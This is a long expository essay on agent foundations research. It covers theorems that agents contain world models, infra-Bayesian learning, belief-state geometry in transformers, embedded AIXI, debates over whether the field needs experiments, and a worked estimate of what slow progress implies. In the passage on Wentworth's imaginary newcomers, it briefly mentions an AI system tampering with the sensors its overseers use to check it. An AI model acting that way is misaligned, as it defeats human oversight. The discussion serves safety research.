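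The new theorem assumes an agent that sees the full state of its environment and is separate from it, so the theorem describes Alexei better than Emmy. It shows that an agent's policy contains enough information to reconstruct the environment, but not that the agent plans with that information. It also doesn't address how an agent should model itself.

Other researchers took up the result quickly. Eight months later, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) addressed the restriction to fully visible environments. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) covers related theorems for decisions under uncertainty and cites a 2026 paper on world models by Alfred Harwood, Jose Faustino and Altair. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) used the theorem to justify training language models to simulate the environments AI agents work in.

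### Learning when every hypothesis is incomplete

Vanessa Kosoy set out her learning-theoretic agenda in 2018. Learning theory is the study of how much data and computation a learner needs to perform well, and Kosoy wanted guarantees of that kind for agents whose hypotheses don't fully describe the world. She and Appel introduced infra-Bayesianism in 2020.

An ordinary Bayesian gives each hypothesis a probability and picks the plan with the best average result. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can instead be a set of probabilities, and the agent picks the plan whose worst expected result across the set is best. Suppose a courier can take a toll road and earn $50 for certain, or take a free road and earn $100 if it is clear and nothing if it is blocked. She knows only that the chance of a blockage is between 20% and 60%.

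| What she assumes | Free road | Toll road | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian who treats every chance from 20% to 60% as equally likely | $60 | $50 | Free road |
| Worst case between 20% and 60% | $40 | $50 | Toll road |
| Worst case after experience narrows the range to 20% to 40% | $60 | $50 | Free road |

The cautious courier may give up some money, but her average earnings will not fall below the worst-case figure as long as the true chance stays within her range. This holds even if the chance varies from day to day for reasons she can't model, or a rival decides when to block the road.

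Sets of probabilities also let a learner hold a belief about part of the world and none about the rest. For example, in an endless sequence of bits, every second bit might copy the one before it while the others follow no rule. Solomonoff's ideal predictor can fail to learn the copying rule because it considers only hypotheses about the entire sequence. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (2026) describes a way to choose the other bits so that the predictor, in its standard form, never becomes reliably confident about the copies.

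An incomplete hypothesis can express the rule directly. The probability that a copied bit is 1 is one if the previous bit was 1 and zero otherwise, while the probability for a free bit can be anything from zero to one. Kosoy proved that, given a countable list of such hypotheses that meets certain technical conditions, a single forecaster will almost surely come to agree with every hypothesis on the list that is true of the data. The hypotheses can be useful even if they leave out most of the world, which addresses the problem of a world too big to model. But the guarantee still doesn't cover a rule that is slightly false.

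The idea of replacing one probability with a set was decades old. Isaac Levi's *The Enterprise of Knowledge*, for example, had defended it in philosophy. Kosoy applied it to an agent that makes repeated choices and sees only the results of the options it picks. According to the references in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026), this work became a master's thesis at the Hebrew University in 2024 and an article in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in 2025. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) claims an advantage for agents of this kind, though it measures them on the worst case, which they are designed to handle.

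In her most recent work, *Stringological sequence prediction I*, Kosoy (2026) looked for methods that predict a sequence quickly and provably make few mistakes. Solomonoff's predictor learns any computable pattern, but nobody can run it. Deep learning predicts very well in practice but has few strong guarantees on how many mistakes it will make.

Kosoy's example is the Thue–Morse sequence, which begins 0110100110010110. It starts with 0 and repeatedly adds a copy of everything so far with the zeros and ones swapped. One of her algorithms stores the blocks it has seen, first pairs, then pairs of pairs, and so on. In this sequence the only pairs are 01 and 10, and the only pairs of pairs are 0110 and 1001. If the algorithm has read 01 at the start of a block of four, only 0110 fits, so it predicts a 1. When several stored blocks fit, it takes a vote.

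A second algorithm is based on LZ77, a compression method from the 1970s that replaces repeated text with a reference to an earlier copy. It makes at most about m log n mistakes, up to a constant factor, where n is the length of the sequence and m is the size of the shortest set of instructions that builds it by joining smaller pieces. For Thue–Morse and similar sequences, that comes to about (log n)², or about 400 for a million symbols. An older predictor based on a related compression method had a guarantee that grows with n/√(log n), which is about 224,000 for the same length. The two guarantees measure slightly different things and omit different constants, but the gap is still very large.

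Kosoy knew of no earlier use of LZ77 for sequence prediction. She also noticed that Porat and Feldman had solved an equivalent form of one of her problems in 1991, though they did not recognise the connection or state a limit on the number of mistakes. The tools had therefore been available for decades, as they had for logical induction.

*Stringological sequence prediction II* (Kosoy, 2026) and *Stringological sequence prediction III* (2026) extend the method to other kinds of pattern. All of this work is progress on fast learning, which AIXI doesn't address. But the sequences in the first paper contain no randomness, and the predictor doesn't act on the world or appear in it.

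### Belief states in transformers

Computational mechanics grew out of the study of chaos, which Altair and Elizabeth had considered as a model for agent foundations. Physicists developed it to find out how well anyone can predict a chaotic system, and it describes exactly what an ideal predictor must track.

Consider a source that repeats a cycle of 0, then 1, then a random bit. A predictor that knows the cycle but not the current position starts by giving each position a one in three chance. If it then sees a 1, the symbol is twice as likely to be the fixed 1 as the random bit, so the chance that a random bit comes next is two in three, and the chance that the fixed 0 does is one in three. If another 1 follows, it must be the random bit, so the next symbol will be 0.

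The predictor's belief state is the set of probabilities it assigns to the three positions. It can contain more than a forecast of the next symbol. The chance that the next symbol is a 1 is one half both at the start and after the predictor has seen "10". But after "10" only two positions are possible, and the next symbol will show which is right, which it may not do at the start.

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, asked whether neural networks keep such belief states. They trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the next symbol from a source with three hidden states. The training data contained only the symbols, not the states. A belief about three states can be drawn as a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state. Theory predicts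 that the points for this source form a fractal.

The researchers recorded the 64 numbers in the network's residual stream, which carries information from layer to layer, and fitted a linear formula to predict the ideal belief state from them. The formula's predictions reproduced the fractal, with an average squared error of about 0.0004. The fractal emerged gradually during training. A formula fitted to 20% of the data also worked on the other 80%. When the researchers shuffled the belief states among the inputs, the pattern collapsed to the middle of the triangle, so the fractal was not an artifact of the fitting procedure.

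The researchers used a second source to test whether the network stored only forecasts of the next symbol. This source produces two random bits, then a third that is 1 exactly when the first two differ. An ideal predictor of it has 36 belief states, many of which give the same forecast for the next symbol. A network that stored only those forecasts would not distinguish such states. But distances inside the network closely matched distances between the ideal belief states (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit), and matched distances between forecasts much less well (R² = 0.31). The whole pattern appeared only when the researchers combined all the layers.

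Shai and colleagues used sources with only three to five hidden states and two or three symbols. For ordinary language, a full belief state would have more dimensions than the network has room for, so the network would have to compress it. The researchers did not test whether the network uses these representations to update its beliefs. Someone had built a transformer by hand that solved the second task without representing belief states linearly, so the theory alone does not guarantee a linear representation.

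*Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) examines how a transformer's attention mechanism changes the ideal belief updates. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) extends the approach to agents that interact, and notes that several fields had discovered belief states independently, including control theory in 1965. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026), by other interpretability researchers, cites both the 2024 paper and a follow-up with nine authors.

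This programme had a theory that researchers could test against trained networks. Belief states also suited methods that physicists had already developed. But a predictor that observes a source has no goals to pursue or successors to trust, so the results cover only a small part of embedded agency.

### Putting AIXI inside its world

Universal artificial intelligence, the theory that grew out of Hutter's AIXI, is closest to the original question. Its researchers already had a formal ideal agent, so they could ask exactly what goes wrong when the agent becomes part of its environment.

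*Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) studies the most direct repair to AIXI, a variant called joint AIXI. AIXI predicts what it will observe after each possible action, but treats the actions themselves as free inputs from outside. Joint AIXI predicts its actions and observations as a single sequence, so its actions are events in the world like any others. It therefore chooses as an evidential decision theorist would.

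Suppose joint AIXI has turned left at a junction a thousand times. It has good evidence about the left road, but it also expects to turn left again. Its forecast for the right road therefore depends on the hypotheses that still allow a right turn, and those may be strange. Standard AIXI may also lack evidence about the right road, but it doesn't have to treat turning right as a surprising fact about itself.

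According to the paper, people had usually assumed that this variant fails, but nobody had proved this or analysed the variant in detail. The paper reports both positive and negative results, and describes them as easy consequences of recent progress in algorithmic information theory.

The other approach is to give the agent a larger class of hypotheses. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* asks which class least restricts what the true source of the agent's observations can be. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* combines Solomonoff's method with reflective oracles, as Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor had already done in *Reflective Variants of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (2015).

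In July 2026, AIXI Labs, a new research organisation devoted to AIXI, still listed among its open questions how to model embedded agents that reason about themselves as they improve. It also complained that academia had largely abandoned algorithmic information theory in recent decades. Universal AI thus had a precise language but fewer potential collaborators than the other programmes.

A reader of the launch announcement doubted that the theory describes real AI systems. AIXI maximises reward, whereas developers use reward as a signal to teach a system what they want. They have settled on methods that make the signal easier to control, so the reader saw little reason to expect future systems to converge on AIXI. A member of the team replied that large language models were the best known approximation to AIXI and that the organisation wanted a theory of what these models do. Researchers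 in the parent field can check proofs about AIXI but can't settle whether it describes real AI systems.

### Who supports the work now

Researchers at other institutions still worked on the subject after MIRI's retreat. Richens and his three co-authors on the 2025 paper all worked at Google DeepMind. Kosoy's 2026 papers list her affiliations as the Technion (a university in Haifa) and the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory. The 2024 transformer paper came from universities and small research organisations, including Simplex, Timaeus and PIBBSS, which runs fellowships for researchers from other fields.

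AIXI Labs has grants from the Alignment Project of the UK's AI Security Institute and from AISTOF, an AI safety fund. In a job advertisement, it described itself as a London non-profit with a core team of three (Cole Wyeth, Hutter and Aram Ebtekar) and offered salaries of £120,000 to £160,000. Even so, Wyeth was moving from curiosity-driven agent foundations towards more direct safety research because he had come to think that superintelligence might arrive quite soon. Short timelines had also influenced MIRI's decision.

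Other groups stayed closer to traditional agent foundations. Altair advertised an independent fellowship in the field in September 2024, and Dovetail sought new fellows in 2025. Organisers also announced agent foundations conferences at Carnegie Mellon University for 2025 and 2026.

### Did the parent help, or did the researchers choose easier parts?

| Programme | Time and people | What it covers | What it leaves out |
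|---|---|---|---|
| Causal models | Two main theorems in 2024 and 2025, by two and four authors | What a capable agent must know about its environment | The agent's place inside that environment |
| Learning-theoretic agenda | Since 2018, led by Kosoy with a few collaborators | Learning from incomplete hypotheses, and fast prediction of patterned sequences | Fast algorithms for agents that act in complex worlds |
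| Computational mechanics | Five authors in 2024, nine on a 2026 follow-up | How a trained predictor represents its uncertainty | Goals, choice and self-reference |
| Universal AI | Decades of work on AIXI, and a core team of three at AIXI Labs in 2026 | Ideal agents, including some that share a world with similar agents | A settled account of an agent that reasons about itself |

The parent fields helped other researchers build on this work. The theorem on general agents was extended within eight months and used in language-model research within about a year. The most substantial successor to logical induction appeared seven years after it. Part of the difference may come from Google DeepMind's reputation and the much greater interest in AI agents by 2025. But reinforcement learning researchers also already knew the definitions and could see which assumption to relax next.

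Richens and his colleagues extended their own results in steps. Their 2024 theorem excluded decisions that affect the environment. Their 2025 theorem included them but required the agent to observe everything, and the 2026 extension addressed environments that the agent observes only in part. A field can progress this way when its questions can be studied separately, which Demski and Garrabrant doubted was possible for embedded agency as a whole. Nobody in this line of work has yet removed the assumption that the agent is separate from its environment.

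The choice of questions therefore explains much of the difference in speed. The causal theorems and the transformer experiments avoid self-reference, and both programmes produced their main results quickly. Universal AI kept self-reference and progressed much more slowly, although it had the oldest and most exact theory of an ideal agent. Kosoy's agenda is in between. Her aims are as broad as MIRI's were, and after eight years her strongest recent guarantees are about prediction.

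The comparison also favours parent disciplines because these four programmes all produced results. An academic who tried to apply causal graphs to self-trust and failed would probably have published nothing, and so would not appear in the table. Researchers with a shared mathematical background also disagreed about what to study. Kosoy is looking for efficient algorithms with guarantees, but AIXI Labs thinks that requiring algorithms to be efficient in the worst case is too restrictive, and that a safety theory built on such algorithms would in practice have to replace deep learning.

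At least part of the embedded problem, however, had stayed open because hardly anyone with the right training had tried it. People assumed that joint AIXI failed without examining it, and the first detailed study got results with existing tools. If self-reference were the whole obstacle, joint AIXI should have been hard to analyze too.

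## Working without experiments

Researchers tested a theory on a real system when they looked for belief states inside transformers. Few people in agent foundations do anything similar, and according to the feedback explanation, that is why the field moved slowly. Agent foundations researchers could check whether their proofs were valid, but they had no regular way to check whether their definitions described real agents.

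### A valid proof about a marble

In *My research agenda in agent foundations* (2023), Altair looks for a formal definition of optimisation. He informally describes optimisation as steering a system into a smaller region of its possible states, and he wants a definition that handles the key examples.

Suppose a researcher takes this informal description literally. She counts the states a system could start in and the states it could end up in, and gives the system a point each time the number of possible states halves between start and end. A thermostat that can bring a room from any of 64 temperatures to one of two gets five points.

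She quickly proves two theorems, and both proofs are correct. The first is that running a system for longer never lowers its score, because any state it can reach in two steps can also be reached in one. The second is that a system scores zero if different starting states always lead to different end states.

Then she tries the definition on a marble that rolls to the bottom of a bowl from any of 1,024 positions. The marble gets ten points, twice as many as the thermostat, though few people would call it the better optimiser. She could accept the result or change the definition. If she requires the system to recover from a push, the marble still qualifies. If she requires it to find another route when someone blocks the first, the marble fails, but so does the thermostat.

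Her second theorem causes more trouble. In classical physics, two different exact states of a closed system never lead to the same later state. The motion of molecules in the bowl and the air preserves a trace of where the marble started, even though that trace seems to be lost. If she counts every molecule, no closed system gets a point. She can't tell from the proofs whether she has discovered that optimisation depends on which details an observer ignores or just has a bad definition.

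Without experiments to guide her, a researcher choosing between definitions of optimisation will probably keep the one that gives the most interesting theorems. Her colleagues will generalise those theorems, and newcomers will learn her definition. After some years the group could have a sophisticated theory of something other than optimisation, even though every proof is correct.

The marble example exposed a possible fault without an experiment, so researchers can use examples to check a definition's relevance, but only where people agree on the right answer. Nobody has reliable intuitions about systems much smarter than people, and those are the systems alignment researchers most want the definition to cover.

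### Altair's case against experiments

People often ask Altair what experiments he plans to run, which feels to him like being asked why he hasn't soldered a prototype. In his 2025 essay, he argues that agency doesn't depend on what an agent is made of, just as addition is the same on an abacus and a calculator. He can therefore study agency without working with any particular agent.

Altair also thinks AI reverses the usual order of science. Scientists normally observe a phenomenon and look for the laws behind it. With AI, researchers already know the laws, which are the mathematics of computation and the learning algorithms, and want to know what will follow from them, such as what fraction of AI systems will show instrumental convergence. This is the tendency of agents with different goals to seek the same means, such as money or power. Altair believes the answers already follow from what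 people know, as the truth of a conjecture follows from the axioms. He accepts that chemists needed a lot of data, because everyday observation fits many theories of matter. But he thinks decades of living among agents and long discussions with other researchers have given him enough information about agents.

Altair's main precedent is computability theory, the study of what step-by-step procedures can and cannot calculate. Altair writes that Archimedes could hardly have developed it, even though he could watch people calculate, because nothing in his life suggested the idea of a computing machine. People in the time of Charles Babbage, who designed mechanical computers in the nineteenth century, could have developed it without knowing anything about transistors. More recently, researchers developed much of the theory of quantum computing before anyone built a quantum computer.

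Two of his other precedents are weaker. He notes that cosmologists built a precise theory of the universe's origin without being able to intervene in it, and that nuclear physicists got reactors mostly right on the first try. But cosmologists had telescopes, and nuclear physicists had measured uranium's behavior in laboratory experiments.

The critic who accused Altair of remembering only the successes gave Einstein as an example. According to a popular story, Einstein said that if Arthur Eddington's observations contradicted general relativity, he would feel sorry for God, because the theory was correct. The critic thinks that people retell this story because it is unusual, and that physics may be a poor guide to other subjects.

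Another reader defended theorizing without experiments with a longer list that included Galileo's idea of instantaneous velocity, information theory, and Erwin Schrödinger's prediction that hereditary material would be an irregular crystal. The reader pointed out that scientists forget most experiments too. If a few great concepts account for a large share of scientific progress, the approach that produced them may be worth pursuing even if it usually fails. The critic answered that those concepts lasted because scientists later tested them, corrected them and threw out their rivals. Someone who can't imagine a relevant experiment has no way to learn that a theory is wrong for the problem.

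The list shows that people can find good concepts by thinking, but it doesn't show how they could recognise them without later tests. It also leaves out what prompted the thinking. That question came up again in the discussion of *We are confused about agency* (Wyeth 2026), which criticises the common refrain in its title. An opponent compared today's researchers to physicists before Einstein, who had useful equations for space and time but needed to rethink both. Wyeth replied that special relativity seems to have grown out of a known problem, since measurements gave the same speed of light for observers moving at different speeds. A third participant thought some of Einstein's arguments about synchronising clocks were still hard to distinguish from philosophy. Even so, Einstein had a measured anomaly to explain, whereas the researcher with the marble had only unease.

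Altair's reply to his critic was more modest than his essay. He said that by "experiments" he didn't mean all contact with reality. Some people found it strange that he never ran PyTorch, a program for training neural networks, but he couldn't see how that would help his current work. He constantly worried whether his assumptions matched reality, and intended to apply his theory once it made strong claims. After more than three years he didn't yet have such a theory, and he said he wouldn't be surprised if it took a few more.

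This is a reasonable way to begin a theory, but it leaves the most informative tests until the end. If a definition is bad, a researcher may lose all the years spent building on it.

### Were there test subjects?

Altair's critic thought researchers already had two kinds of agent to study: humans, the only generally intelligent agents anyone has seen, and language models, which anyone can question cheaply and repeatedly. The critic asked why anyone should trust a theory of agency that applies to neither of these to apply to the first dangerous systems.

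The critic also denied that researchers have all the information they need. People behave like textbook agents in some respects and not in others, and nobody can work out which by logic alone. Coherence arguments are an example. Suppose a customer will pay a dollar to swap tea for coffee, another to swap coffee for juice, and a third to swap juice for tea. She ends up with the tea she started with and three dollars less. Theorists can prove that anyone with such circular preferences is open to exploitation, but not that a trained AI system will avoid them, because that depends on the training and on whether anyone ever offers it those trades.

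Another of Altair's readers had already tried a test, predicting that language models would do reasonably well on sequences drawn from Solomonoff's ideal mixture of programs, using only the examples in the prompt and no further training. The models apparently did. The reader also cited work by Peter Bloem in which training on a similar task improved a model's predictions of ordinary text. The reader called the connection "very loose", and it concerns prediction rather than choice or self-trust. Still, the test shows that someone could use ideas from the field to make a prediction about existing systems and check it.

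Observation can also tell theorists what to explain. One reader, partly convinced by Altair's comparison with computation, thought agency might be more like the subjects complex-systems researchers study, where proofs are useful but people also have to simulate and measure. The reader's example was Kleiber's law, an observed relationship between an animal's weight and its energy use. An animal 10,000 times heavier than another uses only about 1,000 times as much energy. Geoffrey West and his colleagues later derived the pattern from the networks that carry resources around the body. Agent foundations has few measured regularities of this kind for rival theories to explain.

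Researchers cannot test systems against some of the field's definitions. Logical induction, for example, describes only long-run behavior, so researchers would need a version that covers a limited amount of computation before they could check a language model against it.

Capable language models did not exist in 2013, and the AI systems of the day could not discuss their own choices or write useful software. The critic's complaint about language models is therefore much fairer to the field in 2025 than to the people who started it. Researchers could have run experiments on humans all along, although they can't copy a person or read a person's source code.

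### Looking where the light is

Wentworth, who wants more theoretical work, worries about the opposite problem. In *The Field of AI Alignment*, Wentworth (2024) compares most alignment researchers to the drunk in an old joke who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see there.

He explains the pattern with two imaginary newcomers. Alice looks for a way to make an AI system reveal what it knows, even where people can't check its answers. After a few months she realizes she is getting nowhere and moves to policy work. Bob studies debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a human judge. He produces some small but tangible results, so he stays and his funders keep paying him. Over time the field fills with people like Bob, whose output is easy to measure but whose effect on humanity's chances is very hard to assess.

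A third newcomer, Carol, works on Alice's problem and notices that an AI system might tamper with the sensors people use to check on it. She briefly wonders whether one could solve the problem without trusting the sensors, but she sees no way to start and goes back to something easier. Wentworth thinks people flinch from hard problems like this and find a justification afterwards, so arguing them out of one justification only leads them to another.

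Wentworth writes about tangible results rather than feedback, but the two usually go together. If he is right, adding feedback could slow progress on the central questions by drawing people towards whatever gives quick results, whereas the feedback explanation predicted that it would speed progress up.

Wentworth took it as given that most of the field was searching in the wrong place, and referred readers to other essays for the evidence. He also conceded that the selection process would work the same way if the easy problems were the right ones, so a field full of people like Bob doesn't show that Bob's work is useless. A later reviewer thought much of what Wentworth criticised was a sensible preference for problems people could solve, and disliked his speculation about other researchers' mental failings. A more favourable reviewer found the account of flinching insightful, but thought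 people could also do excellent work by following a well-developed curiosity instead of attacking the main problem directly.

Wentworth proposed recruiting people with roughly the technical ability of a physicist a few years past the doctorate and letting them form a community mostly separate from the existing field. In his experience, physicists who understand the hard problems immediately see ways to approach them. He did not explain how anyone would know whether an approach would lead to progress. Physicists may be good at hard problems partly because they trained in a subject where experiments eliminate bad ideas. In a field without experiments, they would still have their mathematics but would lose that help. A separate community would also have fewer outsiders to question its assumptions.

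Theorists can also fall into streetlighting, which means choosing problems because they are easy to make progress on. A theorem is a tangible result, and a mathematician can check it without knowing whether it matters. One participant in the discussion of Altair's essay was "half-tempted" on some days to call all the theoretical work streetlighting, and quoted Conor Leahy, who wrote that people are very bad at long chains of abstract reasoning without regular contact with reality. Leahy was arguing for feedback in philosophy generally, and he didn't require it to come from a laboratory. Agent foundations researchers had good reasons to distrust easy experiments, but they never agreed on another way to decide when to give up a definition.

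### Is "more empirical grounding" a coherent demand?

In June 2026 Fernand0 argued in *Toward a paradigm for agent foundations*, a series of short LessWrong posts, that the field could not simply add some evidence to its theory. In Fernand0's view, future textbooks will either contain a self-contained set of concepts and proofs about agency or they won't. If they do, the theory won't need experiments, just as computability theory doesn't need anyone to build a computer to prove its theorems. If they don't, people should give up on a general theory and use experiments to study whatever real questions remain.

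Fernand0 suggested several ways the search could be mistaken. The question might be meaningless, or it might combine things that need separate explanations. For example, someone in the early 1800s might have looked for a single theory of blueness that covered the sky, lapis lazuli and the use of blue as a symbol of death in German Romantic writing. Or agency might make sense only as part of a broader theory, and its meaning might change whenever that theory changed.

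One reader objected that people want to use agent foundations to solve alignment, so the theory has to describe present-day examples of the problem. Fernand0 agreed that such a theory would be the most satisfying outcome. But researchers might instead learn to understand agents that are more powerful and structurally simpler than today's, just as chemists can make simple materials without being able to characterise every compound.

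The argument is about a finished theory, but researchers have to choose definitions long before they have one. Euclid's geometry is a self-contained set of proofs that no measurement could refute, but people still have to measure to find out whether it describes the space around a star. Similarly, several definitions of an agent could support valid theorems, and observation could help researchers choose among them. Fernand0 allows for something like this, but counts deciding which parts of the theory are worth pursuing as work outside the field. Somebody has to do that work whether or not it counts as part of the field, so the demand for more empirical grounding is coherent.

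Another writer, IanWS, criticized the field's style in *Agent Foundations Reminds Me of Continental Philosophy* (2026). Continental philosophy is a loose name for a mainly French and German tradition, and IanWS was thinking of the psychoanalyst Jacques Lacan, who presented some of his ideas in graphs and algebraic symbols. Symbols can make a theory look precise when its connection to reality is vague. IanWS's example from alignment was a series by Andrew Critch, which introduces "boundaries" through an employee who may or may not keep work out of their private life. Critch later defines boundaries with a Markov blanket, a statistical way to separate the inside of a system from the outside. IanWS liked the series but worried that the mathematics was more exact than the idea behind it.

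Readers pointed out a tension between IanWS's two complaints, that the work wasn't rigorous enough and that it relied too much on formalism. IanWS recommended that researchers state their assumptions openly, ideally as axioms. That would address the lack of rigor but do little about the reliance on formalism, because the researcher with the marble had stated her assumptions clearly.

The discussion returned to whether anyone could do better. One reader thought researchers seemed averse to evidence only because they recognized that nobody can experiment on a superintelligence that doesn't exist. Another replied that developers will probably build only some of the many possible kinds of powerful mind, and that today's systems give useful hints about which. A third asked why nobody had used the field's mathematics to study the language models released since 2022, for example to test whether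 Gemini revises its beliefs as an infra-Bayesian would. In the papers this reader had seen, researchers mostly asked models what they would do in puzzles such as Newcomb's problem, which requires no mathematical theory of agency. The reader thought even a failed attempt would be valuable, because it might show why the mathematics doesn't help with real systems.

IanWS had not meant to dismiss the field, and agreed that theoretical work made sense while governments had no system for controlling advanced AI.

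### Turing's check and the string theorists' problem

Altair's best precedent depends on why Turing developed his theory of computation in 1936. Altair wrote that Turing wanted to understand computation so that people could build better computers. One of Altair's readers recalled a different account from Andrew Hodges's biography, in which Turing designed his theory to answer a question in pure mathematics, David Hilbert's *Entscheidungsproblem*. Hilbert wanted a mechanical procedure that could determine whether any given statement follows from the axioms of logic. Turing worked on real machines later.

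If the reader is right, Turing was even further from experimental science than Altair claimed, but he had a definite target. To prove that no procedure could do what Hilbert wanted, he needed a definition that covered every possible procedure. Anyone who thought his definition too narrow could sit at a desk and look for a calculation that a person can do with pencil and paper and a Turing machine cannot, and a single clear example would have shown they were right.

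Turing could check his definition of computation against examples without running experiments. This worked because mathematicians already agreed on what counted as a calculation in most cases, such as long division. But people disagree about whether a thermostat is an agent, so rejecting a definition of agency because it includes thermostats may not persuade anyone who thinks they belong.

Even in computer science, theorists needed practical experience to see which results mattered. Altair's critic mentioned polynomial-time algorithms, which theorists count as efficient. An algorithm that takes 10³⁰ × n² steps for a problem of size n is efficient by this definition, but a machine that performs a billion steps a second would take about three million billion years to solve a problem of size 10. People who run programs notice immediately that the definition leaves something out.

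Another of Altair's readers compared agent foundations to string theory, the attempt to explain all particles and forces as vibrations of tiny strings, drawing on criticisms by the physicist Sabine Hossenfelder. String theorists study energies far beyond the reach of any experiment, and this reader thought agent foundations researchers had similarly put their work beyond experiment by studying idealised superintelligent systems. The reader said that string theorists used known particles, and agent foundations researchers used existing minds, mainly as targets to fit their models to.

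Altair denied this. He said he was trying to understand agency in general and wanted a theory that made testable predictions about present and near-future systems. The reader answered that, whatever the goal of the research, its method was to study idealised superintelligence, and that the field had persistently failed to connect its models to real systems. Altair replied that most of the researchers he knew of didn't work that way.

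Other readers disputed the account of string theory. One defended the theory as consistent with everything physicists observe. Another thought there were a great many versions of it and no foreseeable experiment to choose among them. A third explained that many versions include the known particles and forces, but typically also a lot of matter that nobody has seen. The real test is whether a version gives the right masses and force strengths, which are hard to calculate, though physicists are getting better at it.

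The evidence here is forum comments about a very large subject, and string theorists might deny that their field has stalled. But the case is useful because string theory had one of the most mature parent disciplines. Physics supplied trained people, journals, university posts and a large body of mathematics, and string theorists still couldn't determine which version of the theory, if any, describes the world. The parent-discipline explanation doesn't easily explain this. The feedback explanation does better, although the third reader's account is also consistent with intrinsic difficulty. If the masses have already been measured and the calculation is the obstacle, more data might not help much.

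### What a parent field could have checked

Turing's success without experiments suggests that agent foundations didn't need laboratories, but did need early and repeated evidence about its definitions. Such evidence can come from experiments, agreed examples, measured regularities or people who try to use a theory. Chaos theorists had dripping taps and the weather to study, whereas the engineers in MIRI's 2017 programme mostly learned whether their code worked.

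A parent field might have supplied some of this evidence. Wyeth argues that statistics, economics, game theory, learning theory and other fields already contain most of the concepts that a theory of agency needs. He thinks it about 65% likely that researchers are wrong to call themselves "confused" about agency, which he takes to mean lacking even the right concepts. One person who replied had searched several fields and found little that helped. In *What's next for the field of Agent Foundations?*, MacDermott thought it uncontroversial that existing theories of agency are not much use for understanding how AI systems might come to pursue bad goals.

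Both sides could be right, because established fields collect evidence to test theories about their own questions. Economists can observe whether bidders in an auction behave as a model predicts, and machine-learning researchers can measure whether a network has learned a task. Neither group had much reason to collect evidence on how an agent should trust a successor it can't predict. Coding agents that rewrite themselves now exist, so machine learning may be able to supply some of that evidence, which it could not do in 2013.

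The parent-discipline and feedback explanations are therefore hard to tell apart where a parent field supplied relevance checks, as machine learning did for interpretability. They can be partly separated using decision theory and string theory, which each had a mature parent discipline but no decisive check, and each left its main dispute open. None of the cases here is a new field with good relevance checks and no parent discipline, so the evidence that a parent discipline is not enough is stronger than the evidence that feedback would have been.

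## Hard problems or few researchers: what slow progress can show

The disputes in decision theory and string theory may have lasted simply because the questions are hard. People often cite the slow pace of agent foundations as evidence that its questions are hard too. How strong that evidence is depends on how many people tried, for how long, and whether they worked on the right problem. Wentworth and Garrabrant argued about this in 2021.

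### Did MIRI aim at a general theory?

That year Wentworth published a plan for AI alignment that began with clearing up basic confusions about agency. He gave the plan a better than even chance of working in time, though his median forecast was that advanced AI was only 10 to 15 years away. MIRI had worked on similar questions for years and made little progress, so he had to explain why he expected to go faster.

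Wentworth answered that MIRI had mostly asked how to build an AI with certain useful properties, such as stable goals. He wanted to understand agents of every kind, including bacteria, cats, companies and markets. Self-copying agents, for example, made him think of evolution. Researchers could extend a theory of exact copying to copying with small errors, which is mutation, and then compare it with how organisms evolve. MIRI had instead studied proof systems that prove things about their successors, which Wentworth thought nobody would choose as a model of evolution. He expected the general theory to be easier to find than MIRI's narrower results, because biology, economics and machine learning all provide data about agents.

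When Garrabrant objected that much of MIRI had been studying agents in general all along, Wentworth defended his view by going through the results one by one. He wrote that the logical induction criterion probably applied to a bacterium but added little to what older theorems already implied about it. *Embedded Agency* came closest to what he wanted, but he thought Garrabrant had started from MIRI's existing problems and looked for what made them interesting, instead of starting from a collection of real agents.

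Garrabrant then suggested that their real disagreement was about self-reference, and that perhaps Wentworth was interested in all agents while MIRI was interested in those that reason about themselves. Wentworth agreed that he would have followed a path much like MIRI's if he had thought self-reference was the main obstacle, but he expected self-reference to become far easier once people understood simpler agents. Both thought that a real solution to the tiling problem would have to include much of the general theory, but that someone could understand a bacterium without understanding a person.

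If they are right, MIRI was attempting the harder problem, and its failure is weak evidence about the easier one. But alignment researchers wanted a theory of machines that can reason about themselves and rewrite their own code, and for that purpose MIRI's record is direct evidence. Wentworth's defence could also be made after any failure, since one can always say that the researchers should have asked a different question. It becomes more convincing only if people who ask that question make more progress.

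To allow for the difference, Garrabrant gave MIRI's years at least half weight. He still thought the record shouldn't change Wentworth's mind much, because the team had averaged only about four public-facing researchers over the previous decade. He thought Wentworth's problem might well get much more attention in the next decade than in the last.

### Twenty or forty researcher-years

These two figures allow a rough calculation. It also needs success rates, which nobody knows, so the ones below are invented and the result is only an illustration.

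Four people working for ten years make 40 researcher-years, or 20 if each year counts for half. Suppose each researcher-year has a 1 in 50 chance of solving a tractable problem and a 1 in 500 chance of solving a hard one. The chance that a tractable problem is still open after n researcher-years is (1 − 1/50)ⁿ, and for a hard problem it is (1 − 1/500)ⁿ. The second divided by the first is the factor by which failure to solve a problem raises the odds that it is hard rather than tractable.

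After 20 researcher-years, a tractable problem would still be open 66.8% of the time and a hard one 96.1% of the time, so failure to solve a problem is about 1.4 times as likely if it is hard. After 40 researcher-years, the figures are 44.6% and 92.3%, and the ratio is about 2.1. Someone who initially thought the two kinds of problem equally likely would be 59% confident that the problem is hard after 20 researcher-years without a solution, and 67% confident after 40.

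Each row below changes one assumption in the 40-year case.

| Assumption | Still open if tractable | Still open if hard | Odds favouring "hard" |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 44.6% | 92.3% | 2.1 to 1 |
| MIRI's work counts for half (20 researcher-years) | 66.8% | 96.1% | 1.4 to 1 |
| The team stays at four for three more years (52) | 35.0% | 90.1% | 2.6 to 1 |
| Twice as many people worked on it (80) | 19.9% | 85.2% | 4.3 to 1 |
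| A tractable problem takes 20 researcher-years on average | 12.9% | 92.3% | 7.2 to 1 |
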